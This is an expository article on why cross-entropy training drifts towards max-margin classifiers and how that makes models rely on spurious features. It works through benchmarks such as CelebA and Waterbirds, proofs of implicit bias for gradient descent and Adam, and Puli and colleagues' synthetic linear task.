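# Max-Margin and Uniform-Margin Classifiers: Loss Functions for Robustness to Spurious Features

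## Spurious features, margins and worst-group accuracy

Many classifiers learn to rely on features that go along with the class label in the training examples but not elsewhere, such as the background of a photograph. These are called spurious features, or shortcuts. A model that depends on one loses accuracy wherever the association weakens or reverses. The usual explanation is that the shortcut carries information about the label, so any procedure for reducing training error will exploit it. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) objected that classifiers use shortcuts even in tasks where another feature determines every label. They attributed this to standard training favouring the classifier whose smallest margin is largest, where a margin measures how firmly the classifier gets an example right. They proposed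 a family of loss functions that push all margins towards a single value.

### A concrete case: hair colour in CelebA

A standard task on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is to tell blond hair from dark. The visible hair is enough to determine the answer, but hair colour is also correlated with gender in the dataset, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, until it classified nearly all of the training photographs correctly. It then classified 94.8% of new photographs correctly, but only 41.1% in the worst of the four groups defined by hair colour and gender, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa,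 Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that networks of this kind fail most on blond men, which would be unexpected if the networks used only hair to classify the photographs.

Gender is the spurious feature here and hair colour the stable one. A feature is stable if its relation to the label stays the same between training and use, and spurious if that relation changes. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) puts the condition in symbols. Split the input x into a stable part x_c and a spurious part x_s. Then

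p_train(x_c | y) = p_test(x_c | y), but p_train(x_s | y) ≠ p_test(x_s | y),

where y is the label. So a feature is never spurious in itself, only relative to some change between two sets of data. (Other papers say "core" or "invariant" for stable.) A stable feature is perfect if it determines the label, which means that y = d(s(x)) for some function d of the stable feature s(x).

### Groups

Each combination of label and spurious feature defines a group, so two labels and a two-valued spurious feature give four groups. Suppose most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The examples whose background matches the bird form the majority group, and the waterbirds on land and landbirds on water form the minority group. Puli and colleagues define a "shortcut group" and a "leftover group" using a hypothetical classifier that predicts the label as accurately as possible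 from the spurious feature alone. The shortcut group contains the examples this classifier gets right, and the leftover group contains the rest.

Group annotations are labels that identify which group each example belongs to. They take work to produce, since somebody must first discover the shortcut and then mark it on every example. Some methods need them throughout training, some only on a smaller validation set for choosing settings, and some not at all.

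Worst-group accuracy is a model's test accuracy on the group where it does worst. Researchers report it because small groups barely affect average accuracy. Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training set, so a model that misclassified all of them and nobody else would still score above 99% on data with the same mix.

### Margin and cross-entropy

In a task with two classes, the label y is either +1 or −1. The model output for an input x is a single number f(x), whose sign gives the predicted class and whose size gives the confidence. The margin is the product y f(x). For example, if +1 means blond, a photograph with an output of 2.3 has a margin of 2.3 when the person is blond and −2.3 when the person has dark hair. A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and a larger positive margin means the model is more confident in it.

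Cross-entropy, also called log-loss, is the usual measure of how badly a classifier does on an example. The model output implies a probability for the correct label, 1/(1 + exp(−margin)), and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = log(1 + exp(−margin)).

| Margin | Probability of the correct label | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.313 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 |
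| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

Standard training minimises the average cross-entropy over the training examples with a gradient method, which makes many small changes to the parameters, each in a direction that lowers the loss. Researchers often call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and Puli and colleagues call it "default-ERM". The loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging margins long after every prediction is correct.

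### Max-margin and uniform-margin classifiers

A model is overparameterised when it has enough parameters to fit every training example, including the noise. For a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, that means having more weights than examples. The ResNet-50 in the CelebA experiment was overparameterised, and it classified 99.9% of the training photographs correctly even in its worst group. Underfitting therefore cannot explain its failure on that group at test time. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues describe such a network as "memorizing" the minority examples, meaning that it fits them using patterns that do not carry over to new ones.

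When one classifier fits the training data perfectly, many others usually do too, and they can use very different features. Two kinds of features matter for the explanation based on margins.

The max-margin classifier has the smallest norm of all classifiers whose margin is at least 1 on every training example. (The norm of a linear model is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.) It is called max-margin because, apart from scale, it is also the classifier with the largest minimum margin among those with norm 1. The two definitions are equivalent because doubling all the weights doubles all the margins.

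A uniform-margin classifier has the same positive margin on every training example. This margin can be any positive value, and the definition places no condition on the norm.

Three training examples with two features each are enough to separate the two.

| Label | First feature | Second feature | Margin with weights (0.5, 0.5) | Margin with weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
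| +1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | −5 | −1 | 3 | 1 |

The second feature always equals the label. The first always has the right sign, but its size varies. Both sets of weights classify every example correctly with a margin of at least 1. The weights (0.5, 0.5) have norm 0.71, while (0, 1) has norm 1. No classifier that meets the margin condition has a smaller norm than (0.5, 0.5), so it is the max-margin classifier. Putting half its weight on the unnecessary first feature reduces its norm but makes its margins range from 1 to 3. If all margins must be equal, the weight on the first feature has to be zero, because its size varies between examples and the second feature can't offset that variation. Using the first feature causes no errors in this dataset because it never points to the wrong label, whereas a spurious feature does so on the minority examples.

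A perfect stable feature always makes uniform margins possible. If y = d(s(x)), then a model with output b·d(s(x)) has margin y·b·y = b on every example, for any positive b. The converse, that uniform margins force a classifier to use only the stable feature, requires proof and holds only under certain conditions.

### The benchmark datasets

Most experiments on this subject use CelebA and two other datasets. In CelebA the label is hair colour, the spurious feature is gender, and there are four groups.

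Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Each image is labeled as a waterbird (gulls, pelicans, mallards and so on) or a landbird. The spurious feature is the background, which is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest), so there are again four groups. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background. It has only 4,795 images, of which 56 show waterbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure accuracy on them. A practitioner would rarely have such a balanced validation set. Sagawa and colleagues point out that choosing a model's settings by worst-group accuracy would be harder and noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training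 set.

CivilComments consists of about 450,000 comments on online articles, and the task is to recognise the toxic ones. The version now in general use comes from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of benchmarks for data that change between training and use. The spurious feature is the mention of any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Earlier work had shown that classifiers learn to associate such mentions with toxicity and then flag harmless comments. Eight identities and two labels give 16 groups. Unlike the groups in the image datasets, these overlap and leave some comments out, because a comment may mention several identities or none. Koh and colleagues split by label as well as identity because two identities could otherwise show equal accuracy even if the classifier wrongly flagged comments about one and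 wrongly passed comments about the other.

Worst-group accuracy is an imperfect measure of reliance on the spurious feature, because a method can raise it for reasons that have little to do with that feature. In CivilComments, for example, toxic comments are a minority of the data, and standard training gives lower accuracy on them whatever they mention. When Koh and colleagues balanced toxic and non-toxic comments in training, without regard to identity, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0% to 69.2%. They also warn that some groups may be harder than others.

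### Why added information cannot be the explanation

Suppose that a task has a perfect stable feature s(x). Once s(x) is known the label is fixed, and nothing else in the input can alter its probability:

p(y | x) = p(y | s(x)).

The Bayes-optimal classifier for the training distribution gives every input the true probability of each label. By the equation, it ignores the spurious feature. It is also optimal on any other distribution in which only the spurious feature's relation to the label has changed. In Waterbirds, a rule that uses only the background is right on 95% of the training images, but one that uses only the bird is right on all of them, so adding the background cannot improve its accuracy.

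So the usual explanation fails for these tasks. The background is informative on its own, but it adds no information once the bird is known, and training can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero without it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur made this point in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020), three years before Puli and colleagues. They called such tasks "easy-to-learn" and gave Waterbirds and CelebA as examples; Puli and colleagues call them perception tasks. Nagarajan and colleagues also observed that in many earlier theoretical models, the classifier relies on the spurious feature because the stable feature is only partly predictive. Those models leave out the puzzling case, in which the stable feature is fully predictive.

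The argument concerns only information, so it does not rule out other explanations, such as a network learning to recognise a forest sooner than a gull. It also applies to the whole training distribution, whereas real training uses a finite sample, which many classifiers fit perfectly. The argument does not explain why a gradient method ends up at one of these classifiers rather than another, a tendency known as its implicit bias.

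Many tasks have no perfect stable feature, and for them the usual explanation can be correct. In the synthetic data of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, for example, the stable feature is the label plus random noise. In a simplified version, the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, and a two-valued spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples. If an input's stable feature is 0.5, that favours the label +1 by odds of about 2.7 to 1. If its spurious feature is −1, that favours the label −1 by 9 to 1. The combined odds are about 3.3 to 1 for −1, so the ideal classifier predicts −1, in agreement with the spurious feature. The training procedure is not at fault here, and anyone who wants a classifier that ignores the spurious feature has to accept more errors on the training distribution. The puzzle and Puli and colleagues' margin-based explanation of it do not extend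 to tasks of this kind.

In CivilComments, at least ten crowdworkers judged each comment and the majority decided the label, so the text does not always settle it. Puli and colleagues concede that the dataset may lack a perfect stable feature. They note that it would be enough for the label to be independent of the rest of the input given s(x). If annotators split six to four over a borderline comment whichever identity it mentions, the identity does not help predict their verdict, and the ideal classifier still ignores it. But Koh and colleagues think it possible that annotators disagree more often about comments that mention certain groups. In that case even the weaker condition could fail, and part of a classifier's reliance on identity terms would accurately reflect how the annotators voted.

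## Why cross-entropy training moves towards the max-margin classifier

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, among the linear classifiers that fit the training data perfectly, gradient descent approaches the max-margin one. The result requires the data to be linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector gives every training example a positive margin. The data are almost always separable when the model is overparameterised. They are also separable, however many examples there are, when a perfect stable feature is linear in the input.

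### No finite minimum

Let v be a weight vector that separates the data. Adding a positive multiple of v to any weights w raises every margin and so lowers the cross-entropy on every example. No finite w can therefore be a minimum, and the gradient is never zero. Gradient descent with a small enough learning rate still drives the gradient towards zero, which requires every margin to go to infinity, so the weights grow without bound.

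This growth doesn't change which class the model predicts, because multiplying all the weights by a positive number leaves the sign of the output unchanged. Accuracy therefore depends only on the direction of the weight vector, which can converge even while the length keeps growing.

### How the direction settles

Each step of gradient descent adds up the training examples, some counting for more than others. Write m_i for the margin of example i. Differentiating log(1 + exp(−m_i)) shows that one step changes the weights by

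learning rate × Σ g_i y_i x_i, where g_i = 1/(1 + exp(m_i)).

The example's gradient weight, g_i, is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. For large margins it is almost exactly exp(−m_i). The gradient weight is 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10, so an example with a margin of 5 is weighted about 147 times as heavily as one with a margin of 10.

The imbalance worsens as the weights grow. Suppose the weights have length R and their direction has settled, and two examples have margins of 0.1R and 0.2R. The gradient weight of the first example is about exp(0.1R) times that of the second, which is 2.7 times when R is 10 and 22,000 times when R is 100. In the limit, only the examples with the smallest margin, called support vectors, contribute to the gradient.

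From then on, every step is a sum of support vectors with positive coefficients. Since the weights grow without end, these later steps eventually outweigh the starting point and all the early steps, so the limiting direction must be such a sum too. Scale it until its smallest margin is 1 and call the result ŵ. Then

ŵ = Σ α_i y_i x_i, with every α_i ≥ 0, and α_i = 0 wherever the margin is above 1.

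This property makes ŵ the max-margin classifier. If any other weights u have margins of at least 1 on every example, then u·ŵ, which is the sum of α_i times the margin of u on example i, is at least Σ α_i. ŵ·ŵ equals Σ α_i, because ŵ has a margin of 1 wherever α_i is positive. So u·ŵ ≥ ŵ·ŵ, and since u·ŵ cannot exceed the product of the two norms, the norm of u is at least the norm of ŵ.

The sketch takes for granted that the direction settles at all. Soudry and colleagues prove that it does.

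### Two examples in numbers

The first two examples in the three-example table above have label +1 and features (1, 1) and (3, 1). For these two alone, the max-margin weights are again (0.5, 0.5), and the first example is the only support vector. Training has an exact solution if we replace cross-entropy with exp(−margin), which it approaches for large margins, and make the steps very small. Both weights start at zero, and we measure time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

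| Time | Weights | Margins | Gradient weights | Angle to the max-margin direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just after 0 | close to (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 18.4° |
| 1.3 | (1, 0.65) | 1.65 and 3.65 | 0.19 and 0.026 | 11.9° |
| 15 | (2, 1.56) | 3.56 and 7.56 | 0.029 and 0.0005 | 7.1° |
| 6,900 | (5, 4.54) | 9.54 and 19.54 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.8° |
| 153 million | (10, 9.54) | 19.54 and 39.54 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ and 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.4° |

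At first both examples get equal weight in the gradient, and the weights move in the direction (2, 1). The second example soon has a much larger margin than the first and contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so the weights then move along (1, 1). The first weight exceeds the second by an amount that levels off at (log 4)/3, or about 0.46. The direction of the weights approaches (1, 1) only because this difference becomes small compared with the weights, which grow like the logarithm of time. Halving the angle to (1, 1) from 2.8 to 1.4 degrees therefore takes 22,000 times as much training.

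### The theorem and its rate

Soudry and colleagues make the following assumptions:

- The data are linearly separable, and the model is linear without an intercept.
- The loss is smooth, always positive and strictly decreasing in the margin, and its slope falls off exponentially. Cross-entropy qualifies. A loss that falls off as a power of the margin does not, and later work uses such losses to change which classifier training reaches.
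- Training is gradient descent on the whole dataset, with a fixed learning rate below a bound that depends on the loss and the data.

From any starting point, the weights after t steps are then

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the max-margin classifier and the remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. For almost all datasets the remainder is bounded, like the constant lead of 0.46 above. Dividing by the norm gives the result: the direction of w(t) converges to the direction of ŵ.

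The training loss falls like 1/t, but for almost all datasets the distance between the classifier's direction and the max-margin direction falls only like 1/log t, as does the gap between the smallest margin and its maximum possible value. Going from a million steps to a trillion doubles log t, so it only halves the bound on the distance. The loss has to become exponentially small before the classifier is close to max-margin. Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why test accuracy can keep improving long after the training error reaches zero.

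Unusually, the starting point does not affect the limiting direction of the weights in cross-entropy training on separable data, because the weights grow without bound and their initial values become negligible. In least-squares regression with more weights than examples, gradient descent finds the smallest-norm solution when it starts from zero, but generally finds a different one when it starts elsewhere.

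A similar theorem holds for more than two classes, and later work extended it to stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a few examples. The theorem also covers classifiers with an intercept if every example is given a constant input of 1. The limit then differs slightly from the standard max-margin classifier, because the quantity that training minimises includes the square of the intercept, which the standard problem leaves out.

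### Neural networks

The proof does not apply to neural networks, because their output is not linear in their weights. The best-known extension covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. A network of fully connected or convolutional layers is homogeneous if it has no bias terms and uses ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. L is then the number of layers.

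Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study the normalised margin of an L-homogeneous network, which is the smallest margin on the training set divided by the L-th power of the parameter norm. They assume that the training loss at some point falls low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and the gap between the smoothed and true normalised margins shrinks to zero. The loss also goes to zero, and the parameter norm grows like (log t)^(1/L), which is slower than in the linear case.

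Lyu and Li's result about the limit is weaker than the linear theorem. Any direction the parameters approach satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for minimising the parameter norm while keeping every margin at least 1. These conditions generalise the rule that the slope is zero at a minimum. Any point that meets them is the global solution for a linear model, but the problem is not convex for a deep network, so a point can meet them without having the largest possible margin. They note that it is easy to construct cases where gradient descent does not reach the global maximum.

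Lyu and Li's proof covers ReLU networks only under gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, because its result for ordinary gradient descent requires a smooth network. Bias terms, which the standard ResNet-50 has, also break the homogeneity that the proof requires. In Lyu and Li's experiments, the normalised margin of a network with biases also rose during training, but they leave a proof for such networks as an open problem.

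The norm is also taken over the model's parameters. In a linear model, each input feature has one weight, so the norm directly reflects how heavily the model weights its features. In a deep network, there is no simple way to tell from a small parameter norm which image features the network uses. Soudry and colleagues point out that this relationship is known only for special cases, such as deep networks without nonlinear units. An argument that max-margin training makes a linear model rely on a spurious feature is therefore suggestive for ResNet-50, but needs separate evidence there.

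### How the optimiser changes the norm

The max-margin classifier depends on the norm used to measure the weights. So far this has been the L2 norm, but another choice is the L∞ norm, which is the size of the largest single weight. Suppose there is one training example, with label +1 and features (3, 1). The L2 max-margin direction is also (3, 1). The L∞ max-margin direction is (1, 1), because raising the second weight to the size of the first increases the margin without increasing the L∞ norm.

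Gradient descent leads to the L2 version. Adam, the most common optimiser in deep learning, can lead to either. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and moves the weight by roughly

learning rate × average gradient / (√(average squared gradient) + ε),

where ε is a small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, that prevents division by zero. While the gradients are much larger than ε, the numerator and denominator nearly cancel, so every weight moves by about the same amount and only the sign of its gradient matters. Steps of this kind favour the L∞ solution. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, the denominator is almost constant and Adam behaves like gradient descent. On separable data the gradients shrink to zero, so any positive ε eventually takes over.

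This explains why theorems about Adam seem to conflict. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Implicit Regularization for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks* that, with ε positive and no momentum (the averaging of past gradients), Adam and the related RMSProp approach KKT points of the L2 problem, as gradient descent does. AdaGrad, an older method that sums all past squared gradients instead of averaging them, approaches KKT points for a differently weighted norm, which depends on the starting point.

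Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that Adam with momentum and ε set to zero converges to the maximum L∞ margin for linear models, given full-dataset gradients and a learning rate that decays slowly enough. The proof also requires the squared gradients to be averaged over at least as long a memory as the gradients, which the usual settings satisfy. With a learning rate proportional to 1/√t, the shortfall from the maximum L∞ margin shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/4), which is faster than the 1/log t rate at which gradient descent approaches the maximum L2 margin.

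Zhang and colleagues argue that their version describes practice better, since training seldom continues until the gradients are as small as ε. They ran Adam for a million steps on 50 random examples with 50 features, once without ε and once with the default value. Both runs converged to the maximum L∞ margin, and neither reached the maximum L2 margin. They chose this dataset from ten because the two solutions differed most on it, so the experiment shows which solution Adam approaches but not how much the two usually differ.

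Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out how long Adam takes to move from the L∞ solution to the L2 solution. If the learning rate decays like t^(−a), with a between 1/3 and 1, Adam's steps become proportional to the gradient after a number of steps of order (log(1/ε))^(1/(1−a)). For a = 1/2 and the default ε, this is about 340, up to a constant factor. The classifier is still close to the L∞ solution at that time, and the number of steps it needs to approach the L2 solution grows like a power of 1/ε. If the learning rate decays like 1/t, that number grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε.

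The delay has the same cause as gradient descent's slow convergence. By the time Adam's steps resemble scaled gradient steps, the weights have a norm of order log(1/ε). Changing their direction takes a movement of similar length, but each step is now tiny. In Fan and Szepesvári's experiments with 64 examples and 128 features, at the smallest ε they tried, 83% of the gap between the two solutions still remained when Adam's steps had come within about 6% of scaled gradient steps.

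Batch size can also affect which max-margin classifier training reaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proves that Adam with one example per step reaches the L2 max-margin classifier on certain specially constructed datasets where full-dataset Adam would reach the L∞ one. On other datasets, one-example Adam maximises a margin in a norm that depends on the data. The paper also proves that Signum, a simpler method that uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, reaches the L∞ solution at any batch size.

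Puli and colleagues state the L2 result for gradient-based training in general. Under particular conditions, Adam eventually converges to the L2 solution, but after a training run of ordinary length the model may be much closer to the L∞ solution. Their theorem about spurious features concerns the L2 classifier, so it does not automatically apply to a linear model trained with Adam.

### Weight decay and early stopping

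Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, usually λ times the squared norm of the weights. The weights then have a finite optimum, which examples with larger margins still influence. This optimum is generally not a max-margin classifier. The optima for all values of λ form the regularisation path. Rosset and colleagues showed in 2004 that, for losses like cross-entropy, the direction of the optimum approaches the max-margin direction as λ goes to zero.

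In the two-example case, with the two losses summed, a penalty of λ = 0.92 gives the weights (0.5, 0.33), which are 12 degrees from the max-margin direction. Reducing λ to 0.0052 gives (2, 1.93), which is 1 degree away. Gradient descent without a penalty was still 7 degrees away when its first weight reached 2. So a small amount of weight decay, with training continued to the optimum, can bring a model closer to the max-margin classifier than a long run without it. As λ becomes very large, the direction approaches that of the first gradient step, (2, 1), in which all examples count equally.

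Stopping early also keeps the weights finite, and its effect resembles that of a penalty. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, compared the path of gradient descent with the regularisation path. For smooth convex losses, the ratio of the norms at corresponding points on the two paths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between their directions is at most 45 degrees. This guarantee is loose, since a classifier that uses one feature is 45 degrees from one that uses two equally. In overparameterised logistic regression, the distance between the paths goes to zero in one widely studied situation, but it can grow without limit in the worst case.

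Wu and colleagues' main results show that stopping training early can give better predictions than continuing to the limit. They assume Gaussian features and labels drawn at random from a logistic model of those features. The classifier has enough weights to separate the training set despite the label noise. With a well-chosen stopping time, the test cross-entropy approaches the best possible value as the number of examples grows, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. If training continues to convergence, the test cross-entropy goes to infinity and the predicted probabilities remain wrong.

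Classification accuracy also suffers. For a broad class of these problems, early stopping comes close to the best possible error with a number of examples polynomial in the desired accuracy, while any classifier that fits every training label needs exponentially many. The stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the result applies to gradient descent with an ideally tuned stopping time.

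These results do not settle whether early stopping reduces reliance on a spurious feature. The harm in Wu and colleagues' setting comes from fitting random labels, and a task with a perfect stable feature has no random labels. Early stopping only keeps the model away from the max-margin limit. Whether the resulting classifier is better depends on which features the model learned first.

People often stop training when the validation loss begins to rise. Soudry and colleagues show that this loss can rise while accuracy is still improving. If the max-margin classifier misclassifies even one validation example, the loss on that example grows like log t along with the weights, and eventually raises the total. Training may therefore stop long before the direction of the weights has settled.

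### How far real networks are from the limit

Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data) without weight decay on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Epoch | Norm of the last layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
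| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The norm grows slowly, by only 6% over the last 2,000 epochs, and the validation loss more than doubles while the validation error falls. This pattern fits the theory for linear models. The experiment does not show how close the network came to a max-margin solution, because finding the largest possible margin of a deep network is a non-convex problem and there is no reference value to compare with.

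Lyu and Li's experiments give a lower bound on the distance from the maximum margin after ordinary training. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for 10,000 epochs with a constant learning rate, and its normalised margin reached about 0.00018. When they repeated the run with a learning rate that increased as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012. The loss in that run fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far smaller than any positive number that standard double-precision arithmetic can represent. Ordinary training had therefore reached less than a sixth of a margin that the network could attain, and the maximum may be larger still.

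A practical network is therefore far from the limit that the theorems describe, but the unequal gradient weights they rely on appear much earlier. When most training examples have margins around 10, an example with a margin of 5 already has about 147 times the gradient weight of a typical one. This pushes the network to raise its smallest margins once it fits most of the data, even if it never gets close to a KKT point.

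The linear task of Puli and colleagues is closer to the theory. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples for 50,000 epochs, until the loss was on the order of 10⁻⁹. If that is the average loss, no example can have a loss above roughly 10⁻⁶, so every margin must be at least about 14. In the two-example case, the weights were 1.4 degrees from the max-margin direction at a similar loss, but the angle at a given loss depends on the data.

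## Why the max-margin classifier relies on the spurious feature

The max-margin classifier in the three-example table put half its weight on a feature it did not need, but this did no harm. Puli and colleagues built a synthetic task in which the unneeded feature is spurious, so relying on it causes errors. They proved that in some versions of this task, the max-margin classifier depends more on the spurious feature than on a stable feature that predicts the label perfectly.

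### The linear task

Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d features:

x = [B z, y, δ].

The second feature is the label y itself, so it predicts perfectly in both training and test. The spurious feature z equals y with probability 0.9 in training and 0.1 at test. The constant B makes the spurious feature larger than the stable one, so the spurious feature's weight gets larger gradients. Puli and colleagues included B to imitate the common finding that networks learn shortcuts first. The other d − 2 features, δ, are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1.

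A linear model has a weight w_z for the spurious feature, a weight w_y for the stable one and a vector w_e of weights for the noise. Its margins are

- majority group: w_y + B w_z + w_e·(yδ)
- minority group: w_y − B w_z + w_e·(yδ).

On a new example, the noise term is as likely to be negative as positive. Accuracy on new minority examples is therefore above 50% if w_y is larger than B w_z, and below 50% if w_y is smaller.

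Puli and colleagues' main experiment is the run mentioned earlier, which trained a model on 1,000 examples for 50,000 epochs, with d = 300 and B = 10. The trained model classified every training example correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples. It was right on about 90% of the majority group and 30% of the minority group, which makes up nine-tenths of the test set. A model using only the stable feature would score 100% on the test set, and one using only the spurious feature would score 10%.

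The loss on the minority training examples also fell almost to zero. The spurious feature points to the wrong label on these examples and outweighed the stable feature, so the model must have used the noise to fit them, which does not help on new examples.

Puli and colleagues report three variations in their appendix:

- With d = 200, test accuracy reached 100%, although the model still put some weight on the spurious feature. A positive w_z therefore does not imply errors. What matters is how B w_z compares with w_y.
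- With d = 800 and weight decay, the usual remedy for overfitting, test accuracy was about 50%. This was better than without weight decay. A smaller penalty made little difference and a larger one made accuracy worse than no penalty at all. Puli and colleagues suggest that a tight limit on the norm favours the spurious feature because it needs only a small weight when B is 10.
- A two-layer neural network, trained on 3,000 examples with d = 100, stayed below 40% test accuracy after 40,000 epochs, with a training loss under 10⁻¹⁰.

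### The cheapest way to fit the training set

A classifier can reach a margin of at least 1 on every training example in two obvious ways, and the max-margin classifier favours the one that needs the smaller norm.

One is to use the stable feature alone. This takes w_y = 1, so the squared norm is 1.

The other is to use the spurious feature for the majority and the noise for the minority. Setting w_z = 1/B gives every majority example a margin of 1 and adds only 1/B² to the squared norm, or 0.01 when B is 10. The minority examples then have margins of −1, and each needs another 2. In many dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to w_e therefore changes that example's margin a great deal and the others only slightly. The squared length of a noise vector is about d, so adding (2/d)yδ raises the example's margin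 by 2 and adds 4/d to the squared norm. For k minority examples the total is

1/B² + 4k/d.

With d = 1,000, k = 50 and B = 10, that comes to 0.21. Using noise to fit 50 examples individually adds about a fifth as much to the max-margin objective as putting a single weight on a feature that fits all of them.

The max-margin classifier relies on the spurious feature because the stable feature is small. The stable feature has size 1, while a noise vector with 1,000 entries has a length of about 32. If the stable feature were as large as the spurious one, a weight of 0.1 would fit every example with a squared norm of 0.01, and the second method could never achieve a smaller one. The result therefore applies to a stable feature that is perfectly informative but small in scale. Deep networks build their own features, and there is no equally simple way to define how large those features are.

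### An idealised case

The max-margin classifier mixes the two methods. A simplified model, which is not in the paper, gives the proportions. Suppose the noise vectors of different examples are perpendicular and have squared length d, and B is so large that w_z adds a negligible amount to the weight norm. Suppose also that the minority is a small part of the data, so it is not worth using noise to fit the majority.

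The majority margins are then 1 when B w_z = 1 − w_y. A minority example gets w_y − (1 − w_y) from the two features and needs another 2(1 − w_y) from noise, at a cost of 4(1 − w_y)²/d. Writing r for k/d, the squared norm is

w_y² + 4r(1 − w_y)².

It is smallest when

w_y = 4r/(1 + 4r) and B w_z = 1/(1 + 4r).

The spurious feature dominates when 4r is below 1, or equivalently when k is below d/4. For d = 1,000, that means fewer than 250 minority examples.

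| Minority examples (k), with d = 1,000 | w_y | B w_z | Minority test accuracy | Majority test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.962 | below 0.1% | above 99.9% |
| 50 | 0.167 | 0.833 | 4% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 0.286 | 0.714 | 17% | 98.7% |
| 200 | 0.444 | 0.556 | 41% | 97.8% |

The accuracies follow from the noise weights. For k = 50, w_e has length 0.37, so the margin of a new minority example has mean 0.167 − 0.833 = −0.67 and standard deviation 0.37. The classifier therefore gets only about 4% of new minority examples right, even though every training example, minority or majority, has a margin of exactly 1.

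Treating the noise vectors as perpendicular exaggerates the effect when there are many examples. Real noise vectors are not exactly perpendicular, so the noise weights that fit the minority also shift each majority margin at random, with a standard deviation of 0.37 when k = 50. Many majority margins would then fall below 1, and correcting them takes extra weight.

### The stable weight is the squared norm

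An exact relation explains why a cheap alternative displaces the stable feature. It is not in the paper either, but it follows from two facts about the max-margin classifier ŵ used earlier: ŵ = Σ α_i y_i x_i, and its squared norm is Σ α_i. In the linear task the stable feature of every input is y, so its entry in y_i x_i is always 1. The stable weight is therefore Σ α_i as well:

w_y = squared norm of ŵ.

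If any classifier reaches margins of 1 with a squared norm of 0.21, the max-margin classifier's squared norm is at most 0.21, and so is its stable weight. The perfect feature gets little weight whenever there is another way to reach those margins on the training set with a small norm.

The same relation limits the spurious feature. The squared norm includes w_y² and the squared length of w_e, so the latter is at most w_y − w_y², which is never more than 1/4. Hence w_e has length at most 1/2. Now average the margins of the minority training examples. This average is at least 1, and its noise part is the product of w_e with the average of k vectors yδ, which has a length of about √(d/k). It follows that

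B w_z − w_y ≤ ½√(d/k) − 1, approximately.

The right-hand side is negative when k is above d/4. With a minority that large, the max-margin classifier depends more on the stable feature, regardless of B and the size of the majority. This argument does not require perpendicular noise.

### The theorem and its two norm bounds

Puli and colleagues proved their result for ordinary Gaussian noise. Let n be the number of training examples and k the number in the minority. Theorem 1 states that there are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that, if n > N₀, 0 < k < n/10 and

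d ≥ C₁ k log(3n) and B > C₂ √(d/k),

then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the max-margin classifier has B w_z > w_y.

The condition on d provides enough noise features to fit the minority examples without violating the margins of the majority examples. The logarithm appears because every majority example must keep its margin, including the one that the noise weights affect most. The condition on B ensures that using the spurious feature requires a smaller weight norm than using the noise.

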